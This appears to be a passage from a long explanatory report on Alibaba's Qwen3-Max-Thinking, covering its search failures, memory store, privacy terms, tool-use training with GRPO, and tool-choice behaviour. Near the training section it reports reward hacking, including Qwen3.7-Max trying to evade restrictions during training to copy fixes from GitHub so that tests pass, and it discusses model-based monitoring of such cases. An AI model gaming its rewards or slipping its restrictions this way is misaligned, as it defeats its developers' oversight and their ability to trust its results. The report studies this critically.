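Other failures come from the service around the model. Alibaba limits each customer account to 15 searches per second. Beyond that, it skips the search without reporting an error, and the model answers anyway. A busy app could therefore give outdated answers at peak times. Developers can detect this in DashScope by checking for an empty list of results.

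Search results can also trigger Alibaba's content filter, in which case the user sees only an apology saying the model cannot answer. Since this depends on which pages the search returns, the same question may get an answer at another time or with search switched off.

Users can catch errors by checking an answer against its sources, but not every interface provides those sources. Chat Completions returns none. The Responses API returns the addresses from each search but does not add citations to the answer. It also shows the extractor's goal and summary, so a developer can compare the answer with what the model read. DashScope returns titles and addresses if the developer asks for them. These lists contain the pages that the search found, whether or not the model used them, so someone checking a single figure may have to open every page.

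## Memory and personalized answers

Memory, the third tool in Alibaba's announcement, gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking information about a particular user that it can't find through web search, such as a peanut allergy.

Memory is separate from the model's trained knowledge and from its context. Suppose a user mentions her peanut allergy on Monday while asking Qwen Chat about snacks for a trip, then starts a new conversation on Friday and asks for a satay recipe. The model's parameters encode the fact that satay sauce usually contains peanuts, but they contain nothing about her, and Monday's conversation did not change them. The allergy was in Monday's context, so the model could avoid peanuts for the rest of that conversation. Friday's context starts without Monday's messages, so the model can take the allergy into account only if someone saved it as a memory and software copies that memory into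 the new context.

### Memory in Qwen Chat

The Qwen team announced its Chat Memory feature on 16 October 2025, three months before it released the January model. According to Pandaily's *Qwen Launches “Chat Memory,” Adding Long-term Personalization to its AI Assistant* (2025), users choose what the assistant stores, and it recalls those details in later conversations. Under that design, the user in the example would have to ask Qwen to remember her allergy, not just mention it in passing.

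In January, Alibaba Cloud said that the model's Memory tool made answers more personal. It did not say whether the tool is Chat Memory, but this seems likely because both belong to Qwen Chat.

It is also unclear whether the model can write memories or only read them. The launch post describes adaptive tool use as "on-demand retrieval and code interpreter invocation", which suggests it only reads them. VentureBeat described the tool as a way to "store and recall" information about the user, but that is the outlet's wording, not Alibaba's. If the model only reads, the store contains what users have approved. If it also writes, it could save the allergy on Monday without being asked, but it could just as easily mistake a joke for a fact and save that.

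Even deciding when to read from memory is difficult. The wording of a question about today's mortgage rate shows that it needs recent information. But a request for a satay recipe looks like something the model can answer from its parameters, and nothing in it hints that the user might have an allergy. Unless Alibaba's software adds some stored facts at the start of every conversation, the model would have to check its memory without knowing whether there was anything to find. Alibaba has not said whether its software does this.

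### How a memory store works

Model Studio's documented built-in tools for the January model do not include Qwen Chat's memory, so developers cannot examine it there. Alibaba offers a separate long-term memory service that developers can connect to their own applications. Alibaba has not said that Qwen Chat uses this service, but its documentation shows how such a memory store can work.

Alibaba Cloud's *Long-term memory* describes the older version, which keeps two kinds of record. Memory segments are short statements that the system extracts from a conversation:

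| The user writes | The system stores |
|---|---|
| I like seafood. | User likes seafood. |
| I am 20 years old. | User was born in 2005. |
| It's raining heavily today. | Nothing, because this is not about the user. |

A stored birth year doesn't go out of date as an age does, but a birth year calculated from an age may be off by one. Someone who is 20 in 2025 could have been born in 2004 or 2005.

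Memory variables are named fields that a developer defines, such as "Dietary preference". The system can fill them from the segments, or the developer can enter values by hand. The model gives variables more weight than segments when it answers. In Alibaba's example, a user plays badminton every weekend, but the developer has entered "swimming" as the exercise preference. The model receives both facts and should favour swimming. This priority helps if the developer has newer information, but a mistake in a variable can override something the user said.

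The current service, which Alibaba Cloud's *Frequently asked questions about memory* calls a full upgrade, has a similar division into fragments and user profiles. A sample in Alibaba Cloud's *Long-term memory API*, in which a user asks for a daily reminder to drink water at 9 a.m., shows the main steps:

1. Writing: the developer's application sends the latest messages to the memory service, with an identifier for the user. The service picks out the facts worth keeping.
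2. Storing: the service saves each fact as a short text with its own identifier and the time of creation, and indexes it by meaning.
3. Retrieving: the user later asks, "What do I need to do?" The application sends this question to the service, which returns the stored facts closest to it in meaning.
4. Using: the application adds those facts to the model's context, and the model answers.

The question in the third step has no important words in common with the reminder, so a keyword search would probably miss it. Systems that search by meaning usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between a question q and a memory m is

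(q · m) / (|q| × |m|).

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Alibaba does not publish its own formula, but Alibaba Cloud's *Core Concepts* recommends setting the similarity threshold, which ranges from 0 to 1, between 0.5 and 0.7. The service discards memories that score below the threshold. In the more expensive of its two versions, a second model then reorders the results by relevance.

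Suppose the store contains "User is allergic to peanuts" and the application searches it for "chicken satay recipe". If the allergy scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the model receives it and can replace the peanut butter with sunflower seed butter. If the allergy scores 0.45, the model doesn't receive it and gives the usual recipe. A lower threshold would include the allergy, along with weaker matches such as the user's favourite Thai restaurant.

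The developer's application starts this search, so a cautious developer can run one for every message. In Qwen Chat, Alibaba says, the model decides whether to search.

Saving a memory can cost more than generating a short answer. Alibaba Cloud advises developers to save after every turn of a conversation. Since commercial billing began on 20 August 2026, each save beyond a free quota has cost 0.03 yuan in the recommended version. At that price, saving a 20-turn conversation costs 0.6 yuan, or under 10 US cents.

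### When a memory spoils the answer

Stored memories may become outdated as people change. Alibaba gives the example of a user who mentions "trying vegetarian food", which the system may record as a lasting preference. If the user gives up after a week and asks for a birthday dinner menu three months later, the assistant could recall that memory and suggest only vegetarian dishes. Unless it explains why, the user may find the menu odd without realising that there is an old memory to correct.

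Some memories go out of date within a day. In an example from the Chinese guide to the current service, a user asks for a reminder to tidy up meeting notes at 10 o'clock tomorrow, and the service stores the request with the word "tomorrow" unchanged. Anyone reading that memory two days later would get the date wrong. The service returns each memory's creation time with the search results, but the model could work out the right day only if the developer passes that time on.

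Developers can limit such errors with two settings described in Alibaba Cloud's *Define extraction rules for factual memories and user profiles*. Automatic updating, which is on by default, lets a model revise memories as new information arrives. An expiry setting deletes memories after 7, 30 or 180 days, or keeps them indefinitely. The preset rule uses 180 days, which would eventually delete both the vegetarian experiment and the peanut allergy. A developer can keep the allergy on record by creating a separate rule under which health information never expires.

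A memory can also be current but irrelevant. In another sample from the Chinese guide, a user asks about any plans for 11 o'clock tomorrow morning. The search returns two nearly identical memories, and neither mentions anything at that time. Both concern a daily reminder to drink water at 3 p.m. and the user's difficulty studying for an exam. They were created about three minutes apart, although Alibaba advertises automatic removal of duplicates. The sample sets the minimum similarity score to zero, so the search returns even poor matches. A weaker model might bring up the exam, but a good one would answer that it has no record of any plans.

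Even an accurate and relevant memory may distort an answer. If a stored memory says that a user has put her savings into a company, and she asks whether its shares are overpriced, the model may lean towards the answer she would like to hear. Personalization should affect which recipes the model suggests, but not how it assesses a share price. Alibaba's launch post presents personalization only as a benefit and includes no test of whether memories make answers less accurate. One such test would be to compare the model's answers to the same factual questions with and without a user's stored memories.

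### Searching memory more than once

A search that returns a fixed number of memories can return too few for some questions and too many for others. *MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many volunteer activities they have taken part in. Alibaba's service returns up to ten memories by default. If the user has mentioned 14 activities in separate conversations, the model will receive ten at most and probably undercount. If the user asks for the name of one restaurant, the same search might return nine memories that the model does not need.

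The researchers' solution is a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, that searches the store for the model writing the answer. It works in rounds, like an agent searching the web. In each round it identifies what is still missing, then either runs several searches at once, runs a single, more specific search, or reviews what it has found and removes duplicates and irrelevant memories. It stops when a review shows that it has enough evidence, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

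Jiang and colleagues trained this model on example searches and then with reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward for a search is

Cov(E_t, G) − Cov(E_{t−1}, G),

where G is the set of memories needed to answer the question, E_t is the set collected by the end of round t, and Cov measures how much of G the collected set covers. If an answer depends on four memories and a search raises the number found from one to three, coverage rises from 25 to 75 percent. During a review, the model loses a lot for discarding a useful memory and gains only a little for removing a redundant one. This makes sense for something like an allergy, since an extra memory wastes some context but a missing one can make the answer dangerous.

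On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, the trained model beat DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a general-purpose model, on the main measures of retrieval when both used the same search pipeline. Jiang and colleagues also report that its retrieval and answers were better than those from single searches or from a version trained only on examples. They work for MemTensor, which develops memory software, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

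The experiments show that a model can learn to search memory, and that a small model trained for it can do better than a general one. They are less informative about the satay problem. Questions about a restaurant or past volunteering refer openly to earlier conversations, so the need to search is obvious. The satay request contains no such reference, and better searching helps only if something prompts the model to search.

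### Privacy and user control

Pandaily emphasises that users decide what Chat Memory saves, but neither its article nor the January launch post describes how users can view, correct or delete saved memories. Qwen Chat may well have these controls. They matter more if the model can save memories by itself, because users would then need to check what it had saved.

Alibaba documents these controls more fully for its coding agent, Qwen Code, a separate product. Qwen Code writes its own notes about the user's role, feedback and projects. According to Qwen, the notes are plain text files that users can open, edit or delete, and the software periodically removes duplicates and outdated entries.

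Developers can list, change and delete individual memories in Model Studio's memory service, but their customers can do so only if the application lets them. Customers also depend on the developer to keep their memories separate. In the older version, a request that does not specify a memory store goes to the application's default one. If a developer forgot to give each customer a separate store, one customer's allergy could affect another's recipes.

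Deletion is not always simple, even when a company documents it well. OpenAI warns that turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete past chats, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on.

A memory store can reveal more than any single conversation. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, means fetching stored text and adding it to a model's context. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory* (2025), based on interviews with 18 users, points out that this kind of memory can turn passing questions into a lasting profile of someone's private thoughts and plans. The sample profile template for developers in Alibaba's Chinese guide has 22 fields, including ethnicity, religious restrictions, childhood experiences, family relationships and negative emotions.

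The privacy terms depend on how someone uses the model. Alibaba Cloud promises developers that it will not use text sent to or returned by Model Studio's API to train or improve models. It makes the same promise for Qwen Cloud, another of its developer platforms, although Qwen Cloud's Responses API stores conversations so that they can continue over several requests.

Qwen Chat's terms are looser. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes its privacy policy as allowing Alibaba to use "de-identified user content" to improve its services, including its AI models. The quoted passage does not mention saved memories, so it is unclear whether they count as user content. If they do, removing the user's name may not be enough to protect her. Although "User is allergic to peanuts" could describe millions of people, combining it with memories of her employer, home town and children's ages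 might identify her.

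## How the model was trained to use tools

Alibaba Cloud describes the training for adaptive tool use in one sentence. The company first fine-tuned the model for tool use, then trained it further on "diverse tasks" with rule-based and model-based feedback. Rule-based feedback is a score from a fixed check, such as whether an answer matches the correct one, while model-based feedback is a score from another model that judges the attempt.

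Alibaba has not disclosed the algorithm, the training data or how much each kind of feedback counted. In its post, it credits reinforcement learning for the model's progress in general but does not mention it in the sentence about tool training. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on feedback, but a company could also fine-tune the model on only its higher-scoring attempts. Alibaba had also disclosed little about its data for earlier models, and Stanford CRFM gave it a score of 0 on disclosure of how it acquires training data.

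Published work on other models shows how training of this kind usually works. Alibaba may have done it differently, but its own earlier models are a useful guide. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models in the original Qwen3 series went through four stages after their basic training on text:

1. A short round of fine-tuning on worked solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems.
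2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with answers that software could check.
3. More fine-tuning, to combine thinking and non-thinking modes in one model.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

The January model's tool training followed the same basic order, with fine-tuning first and feedback second.

### Fine-tuning on example conversations

Fine-tuning for tool use needs example conversations that contain tool calls. The earlier calculation of 123 to the power of 21 could serve as one, with its question, thinking, Python program, result and answer.

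The model predicts each token of its own part of the conversation, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The error on a single token, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token in the example. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.11. After enough examples, the model reliably writes tool calls in the right format, stops after each one and uses the result.

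In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance describe how they made such conversations. They started with existing solutions to mathematics problems, written in words, and used human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to filter out bad ones. They then automatically replaced hand calculations in the solutions with Python programs and their output, and discarded any conversation that ended in a wrong answer.

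Imitation teaches the format well because every example uses the same one. It is less good at teaching when to call a tool, because the right decision depends on which facts the model can already recall, and another model or a person wrote the examples. Suppose an example includes a search for the town where Jørn Utzon grew up. A model that can already recall the town learns to search unnecessarily. It is worse if the example gives the town without searching, because a model that can't recall it learns to name a town confidently anyway.

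An example also shows only one course of action, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the search. Feng and colleagues add that models trained by imitation often do poorly on problems unlike their examples, and may then misuse their tools. Good demonstrations are also hard to produce in large numbers, according to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025).

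For reasoning, the Qwen team kept this stage small. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* recommends using few examples and few training steps, so that the model has more room to improve during reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek's prompts for thinking with tools

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had plenty of examples of long reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but it needed conversations in which the model calls tools while it thinks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of the models in Alibaba's launch table, reproduces the prompts used to create these conversations. The prompts all use the same programming exercise, swapping every two neighbouring items in a list.

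| Prompt | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Reason in a marked section first, then give the program |
| Tools only | Call Python in an exact format; each run may take up to 120 seconds |
| Combined | Call Python inside the marked reasoning, at most 20 times, and never in the final answer |

The model had never seen examples of the combination, so DeepSeek relied on its ability to follow the combined prompt. The company admits that the resulting reasoning may not be robust. But the model occasionally produced a good conversation, and that was enough to start reinforcement learning, which can make rare successes common as long as some occur.

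The combined prompt also includes instructions to call Python early, prefer code to reasoning in words, and "let the code do the heavy lifting". These instructions suit a programming contest, but a model trained on many conversations generated this way may also use code for questions that don't need it. Reinforcement learning would then have to correct the habit. DeepSeek did, however, use different prompts for different kinds of task.

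In an earlier DeepSeek design, the software deleted the model's reasoning whenever a new message arrived, including a tool result, so the model had to work through the whole problem again after each tool call. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and drops it only when the user sends a new message.

### Reinforcement learning over whole attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from conversations it generates itself. It makes several attempts at the same question, each consisting of its thinking, tool calls, their results and the final reply. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so it might search in one and answer from its parameters in another. In the simplest version, each attempt receives a single score at the end.

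Both the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.2 learned through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The standard formula is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the score of attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and A_i is the attempt's advantage. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the earlier question about the population of Aalborg:

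| Attempt | What the model does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches twice and gives the current figure | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Searches once and gives the current figure | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Gives an old figure without searching | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Searches once and copies the figure for the wider municipality | 0 | −1 |

The average score is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

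Training then makes the tokens in attempts 1 and 2 more likely and those in attempts 3 and 4 less likely. Searching appears in two successes and one failure, for a rough total of +1, while answering directly appears only in one failure, for a total of −1. The model therefore becomes somewhat more likely to search on similar questions, without anyone having to label this one as needing a search.

Each update has a limit. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. For each token, the training software tries to increase

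min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, a token from a correct attempt earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20 percent. This stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, which gives advantages of ±0.87 in this example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, which gives ±0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all tasks on the same scale, so a task scored 1 or −1 produces the same advantages as one scored 1 or 0.

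A correct attempt counts for more in training when few others in its group are correct. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) used groups of five attempts by the small model Qwen3-8B. A correct attempt had an advantage of +1.79 if it was the only one and +0.45 if four were correct. If all five had the same score, every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from the group. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time. The Qwen team chose problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable.

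Comparing attempts doesn't always show whether a tool call was useful. If the model searches in all four attempts at a question, the comparison can't show whether it needed to. Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage, so training encourages the second search in attempt 1 even if it was pointless. Over many questions, useless calls should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel out, but that doesn't teach the model to stop making them. Some developers add a penalty for needless calls.

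Rewarding a model for correct answers can also change how it reaches them. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that a single training step moved Qwen3-8B towards its thinking mode, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Tool use can increase in the same way. If attempts with tools succeed more often, the model learns to call tools even without a bonus for doing so.

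### Leaving tool results out of the loss

An attempt that includes a search contains both the model's own writing and text from web pages. If the training software treated both the same way, a correct answer would make the model more likely to write the text of those pages itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to, even if the pages were accurate. Neither change would help, because the search engine supplies the pages when people use the model. Training on the page text could even teach the model to invent search results.

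Developers usually avoid this by leaving tool results out of the loss. They multiply each token's loss by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if it came from a tool. The results stay in the context, so the model still learns what to do after reading them.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leaving search results out of the loss. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small Qwen model, to search a copy of Wikipedia. The model answered an average of 43.1 percent of questions correctly across seven test sets when the results were left out, compared with 34.3 percent when they were included. Feng and colleagues likewise left Python's output out of the loss.

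### Rule-based and model-based feedback

Rule-based feedback suits tasks with a definite answer. If the task is to calculate 123 to the power of 21, the model's answer can be compared with the correct number. If the task is to write software, the code can be run against unit tests, small programs that check whether it does what it should. DeepSeek built training tasks from real bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It accepted a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others.

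Rules like these take little computation and give the same answer the same score every time, but they can be too rigid. Jin and colleagues required an exact match between the model's answer and the reference. Such a rule would reject "Jørn Oberg Utzon", the full name of the Sydney Opera House's architect, if the reference were "Jørn Utzon". Training would then discourage everything the model did in that attempt, including a well-chosen search. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem in mathematics by having the model put its answer in a marked place and accepting any equivalent expression.

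A rule can also reward bad work, since a model that guesses the right answer gets the same score as one that looked it up. Adding more rules may not help, because the model can learn to satisfy the rules instead of doing the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking. For this reason, Feng and colleagues kept their reward simple and gave no credit for code that runs. If they had, a model could have collected points by adding trivial programs to every answer.

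Many requests have no reference answer, such as when the user with a peanut allergy asks for a satay recipe. No fixed rule can recognise a good reply, but a judge model can assess the reply against a list of criteria, using the request and the stored fact about the allergy. The criteria might be that the recipe contains no peanuts, that the substitute would work, and that the reply leaves out unrelated personal details. For general tasks, DeepSeek wrote a separate set of criteria for each prompt and used a judge model to apply them.

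Style can sway a judge model. A warm, neatly organised reply that mentions the user's peanut allergy in its first line might score higher than a blunt one, even if its recipe includes a bottled sauce made with peanuts. Reinforcement learning would then make the warm tone more common without correcting the recipe. A judge without search access may also accept an outdated figure because it has the same gap in its knowledge as the model being trained. Jin and colleagues decided against a trained judge, partly because it would require extra computation and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the exact form of the reward.

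In 2025, the Qwen team combined the approaches in the last stage of training the Qwen3 models, using fixed rules, judge models that compare a response with a reference answer, and judge models that have no reference. A judge with a reference can match Jørn Oberg Utzon to Jørn Utzon, so it can accept correct answers that a rigid rule would reject. Style is also less likely to affect its score, because it has the correct answer for comparison. Only a judge without a reference could score the satay reply.

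Alibaba's January statement uses the same terms, "rule-based" and "model-based", so the team probably reused part of this system for tool training. Relying more on answer checks would favour accuracy on questions with short answers, while using judges more would favour replies that people, or models imitating their preferences, find helpful.

### What reinforcement learning added in experiments

Feng and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes to code use. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized Qwen model from 2024, and tested it on two years of the AIME mathematics contest, averaging the results over 32 runs.

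| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without Python | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning only, with Python | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with Python | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because both models could run Python during the test. Reinforcement learning added 26.1 percentage points on the 2024 contest and 14.8 on the 2025 contest, which took place after Alibaba had released the underlying model. Reinforcement learning without Python added much less, even with 1,080 training steps instead of 400, so the model needed both Python and practice using it.

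The model's behavior changed along with its scores. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as short programs replaced long calculations in words. It ran code earlier in its reasoning, and its programs became nearly five times as long. It also learned to fix its own mistakes without being given any training examples of such corrections. In one attempt, Python returned an error because the program called a function named `greedy` without defining it, and the model rewrote the program with the definition included.

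By the end of training, the model used code on nearly 98 percent of the questions. That may be the best policy for contest mathematics, where a quick calculation rarely hurts, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned to use code selectively. Testing that would require questions where Python doesn't help.

Jin and colleagues compared their search method with several others on Qwen2.5-7B. All the methods that retrieved text used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with three passages per search.

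| Method | Average correct on seven test sets |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Retrieving passages once, with no extra training | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 43.1% |

The model trained on questions from only two of the seven sets, but it beat simple retrieval on the other five too. The prompt allowed it to search any number of times when it lacked knowledge, and it searched more as training went on. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose best average was 33.6 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for simple retrieval. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in sequence, even the larger model got only 19.6 percent right.

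*Search-R1* also shows why the undisclosed choice of algorithm matters. The 43.1 percent came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict each attempt's score, where GRPO uses a group average. GRPO learned faster but became unstable after many steps, and the same starting model reached only 35.0 percent with it. A version of the model that already followed instructions did slightly better with GRPO, scoring 39.6 percent against 38.5 percent with PPO. The Qwen team, by contrast, reports steady progress with GRPO on reasoning problems. Its largest Qwen3 model rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent on AIME 2024 in 170 training steps, which the team attributes partly to controlling how much the model's attempts varied.

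Neither *Search-R1* nor *ReSearch* (2025), which used GRPO for the same purpose, first fine-tuned the model on worked examples of searching. Such fine-tuning is therefore not strictly necessary, at least for a simple tool like a Wikipedia search. It seems to matter more on the open web, since Zhang and colleagues' search agent did much better on BrowseComp when it was first fine-tuned on such examples.

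Each of these experiments used small models, a single tool and questions with short, checkable answers. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues applied a similar approach to searching a user's memories, with one small model. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is far larger and has to choose among three tools, so even if the same method works, the gains may differ in size.

### Choosing tasks to practise on

The tasks matter as much as the scoring, because a model can only learn from situations it meets in training. DeepSeek published its list of tasks for tool use:

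| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search engines |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real programming tools |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real Python notebooks |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Simulated tools |

To write search questions, DeepSeek had one AI agent research an obscure subject online and turn its findings into a question and answer. Several other agents then tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept it only if a final agent confirmed the original answer and found all the other agents' answers wrong. DeepSeek also added everyday requests where searching measurably helped, and used a judge model to score the replies.

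DeepSeek thus picked search tasks where searching was likely to help, which could encourage needless searches. It mixed them with reasoning and general tasks in a single stage of reinforcement learning, which may have partly offset this.

The general tasks were hard to solve but easy to check. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a hotel, restaurant or attraction. The spending limits for the second day depend on the price of that night's hotel. The model looks up prices and ratings with about a dozen simulated tools, then a short program checks the plan. An AI agent wrote the tools, the tasks and the checking programs. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

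Training on these artificial tasks improved the model's results on three outside tests of tool use, while training only on search and code did not. This suggests that skill with one or two tools does not automatically extend to others, though DeepSeek ran the experiment in non-thinking mode and the result may differ for a model that reasons first. If the same holds for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, practice with search and Python would not have been enough to make it good at using memory.

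### Training Qwen3.7-Max for agent work

Alibaba said more in May 2026 about training Qwen3.7-Max, a model that it designed to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with many tool calls. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* describes training tasks made of three interchangeable parts:

- The task itself, such as fixing a bug.
- The harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its calls.
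- The verifier, which checks the result.

The same bug can appear in several harnesses with different tool names and formats. A model that trains in only one harness may learn tricks that work nowhere else. Varying the harness makes such tricks less useful, and combining existing parts takes less work than writing new tasks. Alibaba also reports that performance improved steadily as it added more varied environments, even on tests in environments the model had not seen in training.

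The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* gives scores for Qwen3.7-Max in three harnesses on two tests that Alibaba developed. The scores ranged from 64.3 to 70.7 on QwenClawBench and from 66.0 to 68.3 on CoWorkBench. The older Qwen3.6-Plus scored lower and varied more between harnesses. The choice of harness therefore matters less for the newer model, though it still made a difference of up to 6.4 points on QwenClawBench.

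According to The Decoder, the Qwen team introduced this three-part approach with Qwen3.5, which came out after Qwen3-Max-Thinking's release in January. The approach is therefore better evidence of how Alibaba's methods later developed than of how it trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Alibaba also gave a rare example of reward hacking in its own training. While learning to fix software, the model sometimes tried to get around its restrictions and fetch the correct answer from GitHub. A reward based only on passing tests would give full marks for a copied fix. Tools make this kind of cheating easier, since a model that can go online may find the published solution.

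To catch these cases, Alibaba had Qwen3.7-Max review records of training attempts. Over more than 80 hours of experiments, the model made over 10,000 calls, added 13 detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases. Alibaba Cloud describes the flagging as accurate, but it does not say how many attempts there were or estimate how many cases the model missed. A model may also overlook tricks it would use itself, so a check by people or by an unrelated model would be more convincing.

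Alibaba promised further details in a technical report, and has since moved to longer tasks. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it trained Qwen3.8-Max in several harnesses, including its own QwenWork, on increasingly long tasks in increasingly complex workspaces. Daws (2026), in *Alibaba details QwenGyre to accelerate extreme-horizon agent training*, reports that Qwen researchers have also built a system for reinforcement learning on software tasks that take several hours. Credit is harder to assign in attempts of that length, because a single score after hundreds of tool calls provides very little information about which calls were worth making.

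## How the model decides whether to call a tool

Qwen3-Max-Thinking can call a tool only if someone has made it available. In Qwen Chat, Alibaba provides the tools and the model decides whether to use them, which fits Alibaba Cloud's description of a model that selects tools by itself. Through the API, the model can choose only among the tools that the developer has enabled.

### Enabling a tool

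In Chat Completions and DashScope, developers turn on search with `enable_search` and the code interpreter with `enable_code_interpreter`. In the Responses API, they name the tools in a list called `tools`.

| What the request contains | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| No tool settings | Answer from its parameters and the context |
| `enable_search: true` | Answer directly or search first |
| `enable_code_interpreter: true`, in thinking mode | Answer directly or run Python first |
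| A `tools` list with search, extractor and interpreter | Answer directly or use any of the three |

These settings allow the model to call a tool but do not force it to. According to Alibaba Cloud, once search is on, the model decides whether a question needs it and otherwise relies on its internal knowledge. The sample program in Alibaba's launch post matches the first row, so a developer who copied it and asked about today's weather would get an answer without a search.

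Alibaba recommends enabling all three tools in the Responses API for the best results. It doesn't explain why, but the tools complement each other. The model may need a search to find a page, the extractor to read it and Python to add up the figures. However, each extra tool adds a description to the context, which can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Without tools, six models answered 98.2 percent correctly. With a tool from the same subject that could not answer the question, such as a lookup service for astronomical data, they answered 63.5 percent correctly. Needless calls explain only part of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, though it called the tool in just 7.8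 percent of cases. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-20B lost almost nothing, and a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope returned Flash-Lite to 64.4 percent. The researchers did not test a Qwen model, and their tools were much narrower than a general search engine, so Qwen3-Max-Thinking may not have this problem. A developer can check by comparing its answers to the same questions with and without the tools enabled.

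### Choosing by predicting text

If Qwen3-Max-Thinking works like other published models, it decides whether to call a tool the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time. Some tokens begin a tool call, and the model calls a tool when the text so far makes those tokens likely and the software selects them. Alibaba does not document any separate, rule-based program that picks a tool.

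The same question can therefore lead to different choices. If the model has a 70 percent chance of starting a search for some question, about three in ten users who ask it will get an answer without one. After training, the chance should be close to 100 percent for a question about today's weather, but the model may or may not search for a borderline question. Small changes in wording also affect the chance, since "the population of Aalborg now" suggests a search more strongly than "the population of Aalborg".

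Earlier messages can also affect the outcome. When Paturi and colleagues added a successful tool call to the start of the conversation, the models recovered 410 answers that they had lost when the tool became available, but lost 232 that they had previously got right.

It is also hard to explain why the model made a particular choice. Its thinking often includes a reason. In one of Alibaba Cloud's samples, for 123 to the power of 21, the reason is that the interpreter can perform the calculation, but the thinking doesn't cover whether the model could have done it without the tool.

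Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that a model's internal computations are a better guide to whether it needs a tool than its stated reasons. They tested six models, including four from the Qwen3 series, on tasks ranging from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. They recorded the values each model computed while reading a task, before it wrote anything, and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier would rank them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model.

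So the models had much of the information they needed, but they often called tools anyway. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped only partly, and it stopped the two Llama models from making most of their calls, including necessary ones. The researchers got better results by using the classifier to choose the first sentence of the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

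A model trained to reason at length, like Qwen3-Max-Thinking, may be better than these models at predicting when it needs a tool. Outsiders can't run the same test on it because the test requires the model's weights, which they don't have.

### When a call is worth making

A call is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a correct answer by enough to justify its cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write this rule as

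P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × (cost with tool − cost without tool),

where R is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight given to costs such as waiting time and tokens. Errors that the tool itself introduces, such as an outdated web page, lower the first probability.

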